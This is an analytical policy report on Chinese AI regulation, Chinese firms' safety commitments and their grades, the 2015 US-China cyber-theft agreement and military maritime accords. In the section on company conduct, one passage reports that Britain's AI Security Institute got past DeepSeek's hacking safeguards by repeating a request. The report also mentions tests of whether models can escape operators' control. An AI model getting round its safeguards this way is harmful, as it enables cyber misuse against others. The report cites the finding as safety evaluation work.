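The rules since 2023 have mostly extended the CAC's control over what reaches the public. In March 2025 it published labelling measures, which took effect that September. Services must put a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued rules on human-like AI services, which are chatbots that simulate a person's character or companionship. The rules set security requirements for each stage of a service, from deployment to closure, and forbid providers from passing on users' conversations, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They took effect in July, and by the end of October the CAC had one such service on file.

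The amended Cybersecurity Law looks more promising for anyone interested in research. The legislature's standing committee passed the amendment in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises its article on AI as supporting basic research and calling for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger safety oversight. These are tasks for the state. The article contains no test that developers must pass, but ministries could cite it if they write one.

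MOFCOM and MOST have meanwhile gained power over developers through export controls. On 16 October 2026 they proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would also apply to a company that runs a model abroad if the model contains a restricted technology. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites a state media report from a week later that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licences. So a company that avoids the CAC by serving only foreigners may still need to deal with MOFCOM. The controls are meant to keep valuable technology in China, and nothing in the reported proposal concerns whether a model is dangerous.

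A general AI law would be the natural way to fill the gap, and officials have said repeatedly in 2026 that they will speed up AI legislation. In its legislative plan, published in May, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI, which could mean a single statute or a set of separate ones. The plan also lists fourteen bills that the government intends to send to the legislature and names the ministry drafting each one. None of them is an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the commitment later that month, Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported.

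The NDRC has since become the main body speaking on the subject. At a briefing on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said it was speeding up legislation on the development and use of AI models. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, the rules would cover a model's whole life cycle, give companies transition periods and allow supervised experiments in each industry. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, adds that officials would regularly assess how the rules were carried out and amend outdated provisions.

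The phrase "whole life cycle" matters because a rule that began at training would undo the 2023 exemption. But the official who used it ranks two grades below a vice minister and gave no date or draft text. The 2023 precedent is another reason for caution, because the joint text narrowed the broader scope that year.

### Who could order tests for dangerous capabilities

Beijing might well be receptive if a foreign government asked it to require tests for dangerous capabilities before any company releases a frontier model. The tests would check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape its operators' control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of these risks.

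For a model offered to the Chinese public, the CAC could require the new tests under present law. Article 17 requires a security assessment without fixing its contents, so the CAC could have the tests written into the technical standard without amending the Measures, then refuse to file any service that had not passed. The state's standards authority would have to approve a change to a national standard. The CAC would also need help from MIIT, whose institutes do much of the testing, and from the police and security ministries, which know more than an internet regulator about which answers on weapons are dangerous. None of them has a formal veto over the CAC's filing procedure, but the CAC would be unwise to go ahead without them.

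The tests would be new to the system, because the 2024 requirements were mainly about what a chatbot says to its users. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began to build a safety benchmark for large models. The risks it addresses include data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). A model could meet the 2024 requirements, avoid data leaks and hallucinations, and still be good at hacking into power stations.

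Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run them. In current practice, whoever uses the weights to offer a public service must file, so the developer may not have to file when it publishes them. If a release involved a listed technology, MOFCOM and MOST could delay it under the proposed export controls, but they would have to stretch rules made for another purpose to add safety tests. Amending the Measures to treat the publication of weights as a service to the public would be a cleaner solution. The CAC and the six other signatories would probably all have to agree to that.

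No body can order these tests under the Measures for a model intended for internal use. The nearest existing instrument is the ethics review that MIIT runs with nine other departments. When MIIT published the draft rules for that review in August 2025, it said it would adjust the list of high-risk work as necessary. Adding the training of highly capable models to the list would be the smallest new rule that could cover a laboratory. MIIT would draft the change, and its partners would have to consent. Since an ethics review approves a project rather than a finished model, the new entry would also have to specify which tests the model must pass and who sees the results.

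It would be harder to forbid a company to train or use a model until the state had approved it. That would amount to a licence, which under China's Administrative Licensing Law must be created by a law or a State Council regulation, not by a ministry's own rules. The text would have to define the models it covered by their abilities or by the computing power used to train them, rather than by whether the public has access. It would also have to name one body to receive the results and give that body power to halt the work. The NDRC would probably lead the drafting, and the CAC, MIIT and MOST would each have a claim to be the named body. Press accounts of Wang's briefing do not mention capability tests or a threshold.

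The PLA would be outside all of these rules unless the Central Military Commission (CMC) agreed to them. This can happen through joint drafting. Under the State Council's plan for 2026, for example, the NDRC is drafting an amendment to the National Defence Mobilisation Law with a department of the CMC. Nobody has announced a similar arrangement for AI.

A Chinese delegation that included a senior CAC official could therefore offer tests on public chatbots with some confidence, and might have them in place within a year. Some companies have already made voluntary promises about the models they keep in-house. To make those promises legally binding, the delegation would have to ask for a new rule at home.

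## Safety commitments by Chinese AI companies

A company can test its own models without a new law. It decides when training starts, which employees use a model and when the public gets it, so it can make commitments about the stage before release, where the CAC has no power to give orders. Chinese companies have joined two sets of such commitments, an international one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and a domestic one in December 2024, neither of which is legally binding.

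### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Most were American or European, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The only Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer that now trades as Z.ai. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and he doubts that their absence meant a lack of interest.

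The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all, in the extreme case, if no safeguard can keep its risks below those thresholds;
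- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The promise not to develop a model goes well beyond anything a Chinese ministry could have offered under existing rules, but it gives foreign governments little to rely on. Companies agreed to share the more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, which in Zhipu's case means the Chinese government.

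The British government added signatories to the list in February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that they included 01.AI, a Chinese developer founded by the investor Kai-fu Lee. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

### The December 2024 commitments and their revision

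The domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, came from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that MIIT guides. MIIT's research academy, CAICT, runs the alliance's secretariat. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and the security company 360 also signed, as did two state-owned businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on the list in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

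The companies promised to appoint a safety team with a named leader, test models before releasing or updating them, protect training data and users' data, secure the systems their models run on, tell the public what a model can and cannot do, and study the risks of new applications such as AI agents.

In July 2025 CAICT led a revision of the commitments, issued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions. Yu Xiaohui, then the head of CAICT, presented it. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) contains the Chinese and English texts.

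| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | Revision, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Before deployment; where appropriate, before and during training | Before release or update, with risk management over the whole life cycle | Unchanged |
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition | Unchanged |
| If safeguards fail | Do not develop or deploy | No promise to stop | No promise to stop |
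| Frontier risks | Severe and novel threats | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Misuse in high-risk settings |
| Open release of models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" | Unchanged |
| International cooperation | Work toward information sharing | No promise | Share experience of assessing and reducing risks |

The revision brought the pledge closer to Western concerns about misuse, but the same paragraph dropped the companies' promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The drafters may have thought the general wording covered this. A foreign government worried about loss of control would still have preferred the older sentence.

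Singer attributes the missing red lines to Beijing's wish to show that it was embracing AI, since strict limits might have reminded investors of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The tests that the companies promised also have a commercial slant, concentrating on a model's reasoning and its reliability in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A company could fully keep that promise without testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

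AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the 2025 round. The published revision doesn't list companies, so it is hard to tell which ones declined and which had nothing to sign. DeepSeek and other signatories had reportedly published accounts through CAICT of how they were carrying out the December commitments.

### What the companies have published

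The most thorough independent assessment of Chinese firms is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its staff gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The final score is the average across six areas, with an A worth 4.0.

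| Area | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic, the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 |

None of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published a safety framework, although doing so by February 2025 was Zhipu's main promise. The experts gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for signing commitments and having safety teams, but one expert called the commitments "generic". They also found almost no tests for dangerous capabilities to assess. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

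In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's safety framework as published and partly implemented, but the 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* reports that Z.ai has not published one. The 2026 edition is the better guide because it repeats this finding in several places and recommends that Z.ai publish a framework. The earlier entry may have rested on the company's own account. Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and both scored lower in 2026.

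These grades measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. Disclosure was one of the promises, though, so low marks for it still count against the signatories. The 2026 edition covers only three of the seventeen companies that signed in December 2024, leaving out ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

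The clearest evidence of restraint came on 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Its reason was that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and brought in selected security partners for the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for access to their most capable hacking models, and this requirement has no end date.

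Delaying the release of an open model matters because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. But two weeks is short, and Z.ai had not publicly set a threshold beforehand that would have required it to wait.

In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi model in cyberattacks. Moonshot had not signed the December pledge, which suggests that even companies that did not sign are worried about hacking.

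CAICT tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking by repeating the request. Among Chinese developers, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to a Seoul-style framework, publishing a risk strategy and test results in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. The laboratory is a research institute and signed neither pledge as a company.

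### How the state guides AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In state-owned companies such as China Mobile, that organisation discusses major decisions before management makes them. In a private company it has no such formal role, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it influences model releases.

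Regulators have more visible ways to influence companies, starting with filing requirements. According to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), the CAC published examples of measures taken by leading companies during its 2026 enforcement campaign. Huawei added checks on filing and labelling to its app store, MiniMax blocked users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek built anomaly detection into its data collection. Article 14 of the 2023 Measures also requires providers that find illegal content or misuse to stop it and report it to the authorities (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications*, 2025).

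The state has also intervened openly in chips and foreign deals. The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. In January 2026 MOFCOM said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese rules on exports and overseas investment.

Instructions to Chinese companies themselves are harder to confirm, because the evidence is mostly press reports that rest on unnamed sources:

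- **Travel.** The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States.
- **Chips.** The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.
- **Procurement.** Reuters reported two months later that data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese AI chips.
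- **Models and investment.** In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models, as well as restrictions on funding for start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026).

No ministry has published the instructions on travel, chips or procurement. The reports about models are better supported. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a second account, from the Financial Times, that MOFCOM was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) stressed that no rule had been published at that point. The October proposal from MOFCOM and MOST supports the reports of export talks, but not the part about funding, which the reported proposal did not cover.

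### State policy or the companies' own interest

The December pledge can reasonably be read as state policy, since MIIT's academy organised it, wrote the revision, and promised to follow up with disclosure and testing. The pledge also has a precedent in 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that, according to Singer, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, pledges let officials learn what companies will accept before drafting binding rules. State media have also used the December pledge for publicity, with China Daily presenting the seventeen companies' commitments alongside the government's own AI safety framework.

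The companies have their own motives, and Zhipu is the best example. It signed in Seoul seven months before China had a domestic pledge, while other Chinese companies that the organisers had approached did not sign. If Beijing had wanted to show Chinese support at the summit, more of them would probably have signed.

Foreign buyers also have reason to ask about safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Chinese open models are now part of workflows around the world. The 2025 revision seems to address both domestic and foreign audiences. In Chinese, the signatories call their promises a key to winning "society's trust" (*shehui xinren*), while the English version has "the trust of the international community".

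The reason for the GLM-5.3 delay is less clear. Beijing had allowed the open release of GLM-5.2 and other strong models, and Tech Policy Press concludes from this that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. That makes a state order to delay the next model less likely. But MOFCOM had reportedly been consulting Zhipu on export controls only weeks earlier, so the company had good reason to look responsible. Its executives may have been thinking about regulators, customers and hackers all at once, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

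The December pledge looks mainly like state-organised policy that companies had little reason to refuse. Zhipu's signature in Seoul and its handling of GLM-5.3 look more like its own choices, made within limits that the state could tighten at any time. A published instruction to delay the weights would change this assessment of GLM-5.3. If CAICT named companies that failed its tests, the December pledge would start to resemble regulation.

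### What a foreign government could rely on

Foreign governments can most safely rely on evidence they can check themselves. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, any competent institute abroad can test the model without trusting the developer or Beijing. Published benchmark scores are also useful because others can repeat the tests. But a foreign institute can run its own tests only once everyone else can download the model too.

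A foreign government could not safely rely on a Chinese AI company to stop training a dangerous model, disclose one used only in-house, or give warning after an accident. The companies have published no thresholds that would trigger a halt, and outsiders would not know if one had been crossed. Chinese companies must by law report certain problems to their own authorities, and a company that told a foreign government first might be taking a serious risk. Under the proposed export controls, even lending an unreleased model to a foreign testing institute might require a licence if the model contained a listed technology.

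Voluntary promises by American AI companies have also proved weak. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. There is more evidence about the American companies, though, because they have published frameworks that outsiders can compare with their conduct.

A foreign government would do better to approach the regulators for anything that has to last. Writers at Lawfare expect Beijing eventually to restrain the release of very capable models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Party, and they want Washington to help shape those rules now. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* also describes signs that officials may vary controls on open models according to risk. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points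 out that it is still unclear whether officials are mainly worried about safety or about losing valuable technology. Either way, a foreign government would need Beijing's consent to see the test results.

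## The 2015 US–China cyber agreement

Beijing has once before promised Washington to restrain conduct that foreigners could barely verify. In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. American prosecutors had accused PLA officers of such theft, but China sent its police minister to lead the talks that followed. This is the clearest case on record of a counterpart mismatch, in which the officials negotiating do not control the conduct under discussion.

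### The indictment and the sanctions threat

The United States accepts that all states spy on each other for national security, but it objects to governments that hack foreign companies and pass the secrets to domestic ones, as Burke (2021) explains in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*. Before 2015, no Chinese leader had recognised this distinction, and China denied that it hacked anyone.

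The denial became harder to maintain in February 2013, when the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the PLA. Obama raised the subject with Xi at a summit in California that June. By then Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying had weakened the American position, according to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016).

In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398, part of the PLA's Third Department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* (2014) alleges that three of them broke into companies' networks and the other two managed the internet accounts that the hackers used. The victims included U.S. Steel, the aluminium maker Alcoa and Westinghouse, which designs nuclear power plants. These were the first American charges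 against foreign officials for commercial hacking. China denied the charges, and talks between the two governments on cybersecurity stopped.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze the property of anyone behind serious cyberattacks, including the theft of trade secrets. This put Chinese companies at risk as well as soldiers. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that officials had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi was due in Washington for his first state visit a few weeks later.

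### Meng Jianzhu's mission

After the reports appeared, China sent Meng Jianzhu to Washington from 9 to 12 September. Meng was a Politburo member and ran the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that oversees the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security. He travelled as Xi's special envoy, according to the White House's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), and met the secretary of homeland security, the director of the FBI and the national security adviser. *China, U.S. reach important consensus on cyber security* (2015) lists officials from the ministries of public security, state security, justice and information technology in his delegation, but no one from the PLA.

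Meng outranked every minister involved, and his commission supervised two of the ministries that mattered most. But neither his rank nor his commission gave him power over the military, so his authority on PLA matters came only from the message he carried from Xi.

China signaled that it was willing to stop using state resources to steal American business secrets, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported from interviews with former officials. On the last night of the visit, the two sides still had not agreed on a text. Junior Chinese officials went to the White House grounds at 9 p.m. but could not get past the Secret Service gatehouse. They met the Americans at a hotel instead, where about two dozen officials and interpreters worked until 3 a.m.

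The hardest point was the American demand that Xi say publicly that China would not help companies steal intellectual property. This nearly ended the talks, since China had always denied doing so, but Beijing gave way. In return, the American side said privately that it would not pursue sanctions. Fortune (2015) reported a few days later that the sanctions were on hold but remained possible. Obama kept up public pressure and on 16 September called Chinese cyber theft "an act of aggression", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

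Two of the American participants told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials accepted the deal because they feared that sanctions would spoil the visit. The Chinese side has given no comparable account. But the timing supports the American one, since Meng flew to Washington within days of the first reports about sanctions.

### What the promise covered

Xi made the pledge to business leaders in Seattle and then beside Obama in Washington on 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give companies a competitive advantage.

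The promise covered theft meant to benefit companies, but not spying for the state. A few months earlier, according to American officials, Chinese hackers had taken the personal records of more than 22 million current and former federal employees. The same theft a year later would not have broken the agreement, because no company stood to gain. The word "knowingly" also allowed a government to say it had been unaware of what its contractors were doing.

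Burke points out that neither leader explained where national security ended and commerce began. Many technologies have both civilian and military uses. If a Chinese unit stole navigation software from an American company, Beijing could say it wanted the software for its missiles, and an outsider would need to know who received the files to prove otherwise.

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases, to set up a hotline for cases that stalled, and to hold ministerial talks twice a year. They did not agree on any form of inspection. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate a few days later that he was somewhat sceptical, according to the Observer Research Foundation. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, adopted the promise in almost identical wording, and China made similar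 deals with Britain and other countries.

### Who ran the talks and who did the hacking

The first meeting took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. Guo Shengkun, minister of public security and a state councillor (a cabinet post one grade above minister), led the Chinese side. His counterparts were the US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) names seven Chinese bodies, not including the PLA. The table compares the Chinese bodies' representation at the dialogue with the roles in hacking that American officials and security firms attributed to them.

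| Chinese body | Place in the dialogue | Alleged part in commercial hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Led the Chinese side | None in the cases described here |
| Ministry of State Security | Sent representatives | The main culprit by 2018 |
| PLA | Not listed | Unit 61398, charged in 2014 |
| Party's political and legal commission | Sent representatives | None |
| MFA, MIIT, Ministry of Justice, State Internet Information Office (the CAC's state name at the time) | Sent representatives | None |

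Guo could order the police to investigate a criminal gang or answer an American request for evidence, but he could not order Unit 61398, a military unit, to close an operation. His authority over the Ministry of State Security was less clear. It had the same rank as his own ministry, but he personally outranked its minister, and the Party commission that supervised both ministries was represented in the delegation. The delegation included people who could have passed on an order from Beijing for state security officers to stop, but whether any of them did so is unknown.

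Calling the talks a dialogue on cybercrime probably made it easier for China to take part. The term suggests ordinary criminals, whom the police of both countries can pursue together, more than officers acting on orders. It also let Guo avoid admitting that the state had any hackers.

Despite the mismatch, the dialogue produced results on matters that the police controlled. At the second round, in Beijing in June 2016, Guo met an under secretary of homeland security because the two American principals had stayed home to deal with the Orlando shooting, according to The Diplomat (2016). The two sides settled the scope and procedures of the hotline and promised to test it before September. The U.S. Department of Justice's outcome summary, *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), described the talks as meant to carry out the consensus between the two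 presidents. A leaders' consensus normally reaches Chinese officials this way, and Guo's instructions presumably came from that consensus.

At the third round, in December 2016, the two governments welcomed the launch of the hotline and repeated the promise on commercial theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The hotline had started working almost fifteen months after the presidents announced it, a useful comparison for the AI incident channel of 2026. It was for cases where one side felt the other was slow to answer a request. It gave the Americans a way to reach the Chinese police, who could explain a military operation only if the PLA told them about it.

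### Evidence on compliance

The best public count of Chinese hacking in these years comes from FireEye. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Using FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products, they found that these groups had successfully entered victims' networks remotely 262 times since early 2013. Of these entries, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

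Chinese cyber espionage had fallen steeply. FireEye's researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). They had tracked 60 to 70 active groups in 2013. Between September 2015 and June 2016 they saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the rival firm CrowdStrike, said in April 2017 that Chinese hacks against American companies had fallen by more than 90% in a year and a half.

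FireEye counted only intrusions against its own customers and the victims who called it in, and it identified the hackers from clues such as working hours, language settings and shared tools. The 262 entries also include government victims and thefts with a military purpose, which the agreement allowed. Even so, two competing firms reported a fall of about 90%, which is hard to explain by a change in customers.

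Some of the remaining cases show how hard it was to judge compliance. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group spent months inside an American technology company and packaged files on navigation software, apparently to send them out. FireEye did not say whether either case broke the promise, because it could not see who would use the data.

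By 2018 the American government had concluded that China was no longer keeping its 2015 promise. A presidential memorandum that March (Federal Register, 2018) stated that China conducted and supported theft from the networks of American companies. In November the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) added that such theft had become more frequent. CrowdStrike saw Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye saw dormant groups become active again. Attorney General Jeff Sessions said that China had obviously not kept its commitment, and Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency described a resurgence over the previous year.

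The Trade Representative's office had a reason to find a violation, because it was using these findings to justify tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. It also gave no monthly count to compare with FireEye's. But the private firms had also reported the earlier fall, so their reports of a rise deserve some trust.

In October 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese intelligence officers, six hackers they paid, and two agents inside a French aerospace company. The indictment listed 13 victims. One target was a jet engine that French and American companies were developing together while a Chinese state company wanted to build its own. One officer told a colleague that he would bring the "horse", a piece of malware, that evening, and suggested that someone take the Frenchmen out to dinner. That year, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said the Ministry of State Security was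 behind most Chinese breaches of American companies.

The indictment is stronger evidence of who did the hacking than of whether China broke its promise. The campaign it describes lasted at least five years and must have begun by 2013, so some or all of these thefts may predate the agreement. It does show state security officers hiring outsiders, which makes it easier for their ministry to deny knowledge of the hacking.

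### Why the hacking fell

The agreement cannot have started the decline in intrusions, which FireEye dates from the middle of 2014, more than a year earlier. The number dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye suspects that someone may have ordered this to avoid embarrassment. The decline also extended beyond the agreement's scope, to public bodies and to organisations in 25 other countries. If the agreement had been the main cause, theft from American companies should have fallen much more than other intrusions.

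The agreement may still have helped keep the numbers low in 2016. FireEye's chart cannot show whether it did, because the numbers were already falling and nobody knows what they would have been without a deal.

The May 2014 indictment fits the timing better, since the decline began within weeks of it. The analyst James Lewis thought the Chinese had found the experience unpleasant and did not want to repeat it. That is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing, and Xi was also changing the PLA during the same months.

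One of those changes was a reorganisation of China's hackers. FireEye describes steps to centralise them from 2014 onward, and on 31 December 2015 Xi moved the military's cyber units into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. The new branch came too late to explain the start of the decline, but units may well be less active for a while when their commanders change.

Xi's campaign against corruption began before the agreement, and some experts told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to stop officers who hacked companies to enrich themselves and their friends. If so, freelance theft should have largely stopped while hacking under orders continued. FireEye did find an uneven pattern, with no sign of a coordinated shift. One group kept the same tools for two years, and another stopped attacking Americans but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. This is some evidence for many local causes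 rather than a single order from the top. It does not show whether the anti-corruption campaign or the military reorganisation was responsible, because outsiders cannot tell which intrusions an officer carried out for private gain.

Better concealment is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the number of detected intrusions falls whether hackers stop or hide. According to experts cited by the Trade Representative's office, Chinese hackers had turned by 2018 to generic tools that leave few traces. But some were still being detected in 2016. Reuters (2016) reported that a researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky saw a burst of new activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, and that one group seemed to have dropped the American energy sector for Russian government targets. Hackers who had only learned to hide would probably have hidden from Kaspersky too, so some of the fall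 in America looks like a real change of targets. Investigators could settle more of this by publishing how many intrusions discovered later had begun in 2015 and 2016.

The return of the hacking does not settle the argument either. In 2018, CrowdStrike's technology chief said the hacking had resumed about a year and a half earlier, which would be late 2016 or early 2017. By then the new military branch had been running for a year and Donald Trump had won or taken office. Burke suggests that Xi may have seen his promise as a personal one to Obama that lapsed when Obama left office. She also notes that the Trump administration began to describe economic security as national security, which gave Beijing a reason to treat the theft of commercial technology as ordinary spying.

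## Military agreements on ships and aircraft, 1998 to 2026

The PLA took no part in the cybercrime talks, but it deals directly with the US military on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. The two sides signed a maritime agreement in 1998 and two memoranda in 2014, and their officers met twice in November 2026. PLA officers negotiated the 2014 memoranda, so the negotiators belonged to the organisation that had to keep the promises. China's record on these agreements is therefore a useful guide to what it could promise on military AI and how long such a promise might last.

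### Who speaks for the armed forces

The PLA answers to the CMC, not the cabinet, so a diplomat cannot order a naval commander to keep his ships away from an American destroyer, or promise that the commander will do so. The foreign minister would have to take the matter to Xi.

China's defence minister does not command troops. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2005), a study for the US Congress, explains that the Defence Ministry and its titles are used for contacts with foreign militaries. The American defence secretary passes the president's orders to the forces, so when the two meet, only the American can give orders to the ships and aircraft under discussion.

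Some Chinese defence ministers have had real power because they held other posts. Cao Gangchuan, who visited Washington in 2003, was also a vice chairman of the CMC and a member of the Politburo. Admiral Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, held neither position. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) lists the CMC's members as Xi, two vice chairs, the heads of its joint staff and political departments, and the head of its discipline body.

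The CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation handles routine contact with foreign armed forces. Its deputy director, Major General Ye Jiang, met an American deputy assistant secretary in Washington in December 2025 for the annual defence policy talks, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) from the U.S. Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls the defence department. The office does not command fleets or squadrons, so the CMC can send officers who do. When the two militaries first held a working group on crisis communications, by video in October 2020, the Chinese delegation also included representatives of the CMC's Joint Staff Department and the Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, Defense-Aerospace (2020) reported.

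Chinese diplomats do meet Pentagon officials. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu met Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, during a visit in July 2026, according to Global Times (2026). The Foreign Ministry said the visit was about carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Ma could explain that policy to Colby, but any change in how Chinese pilots fly would have to come from the military.

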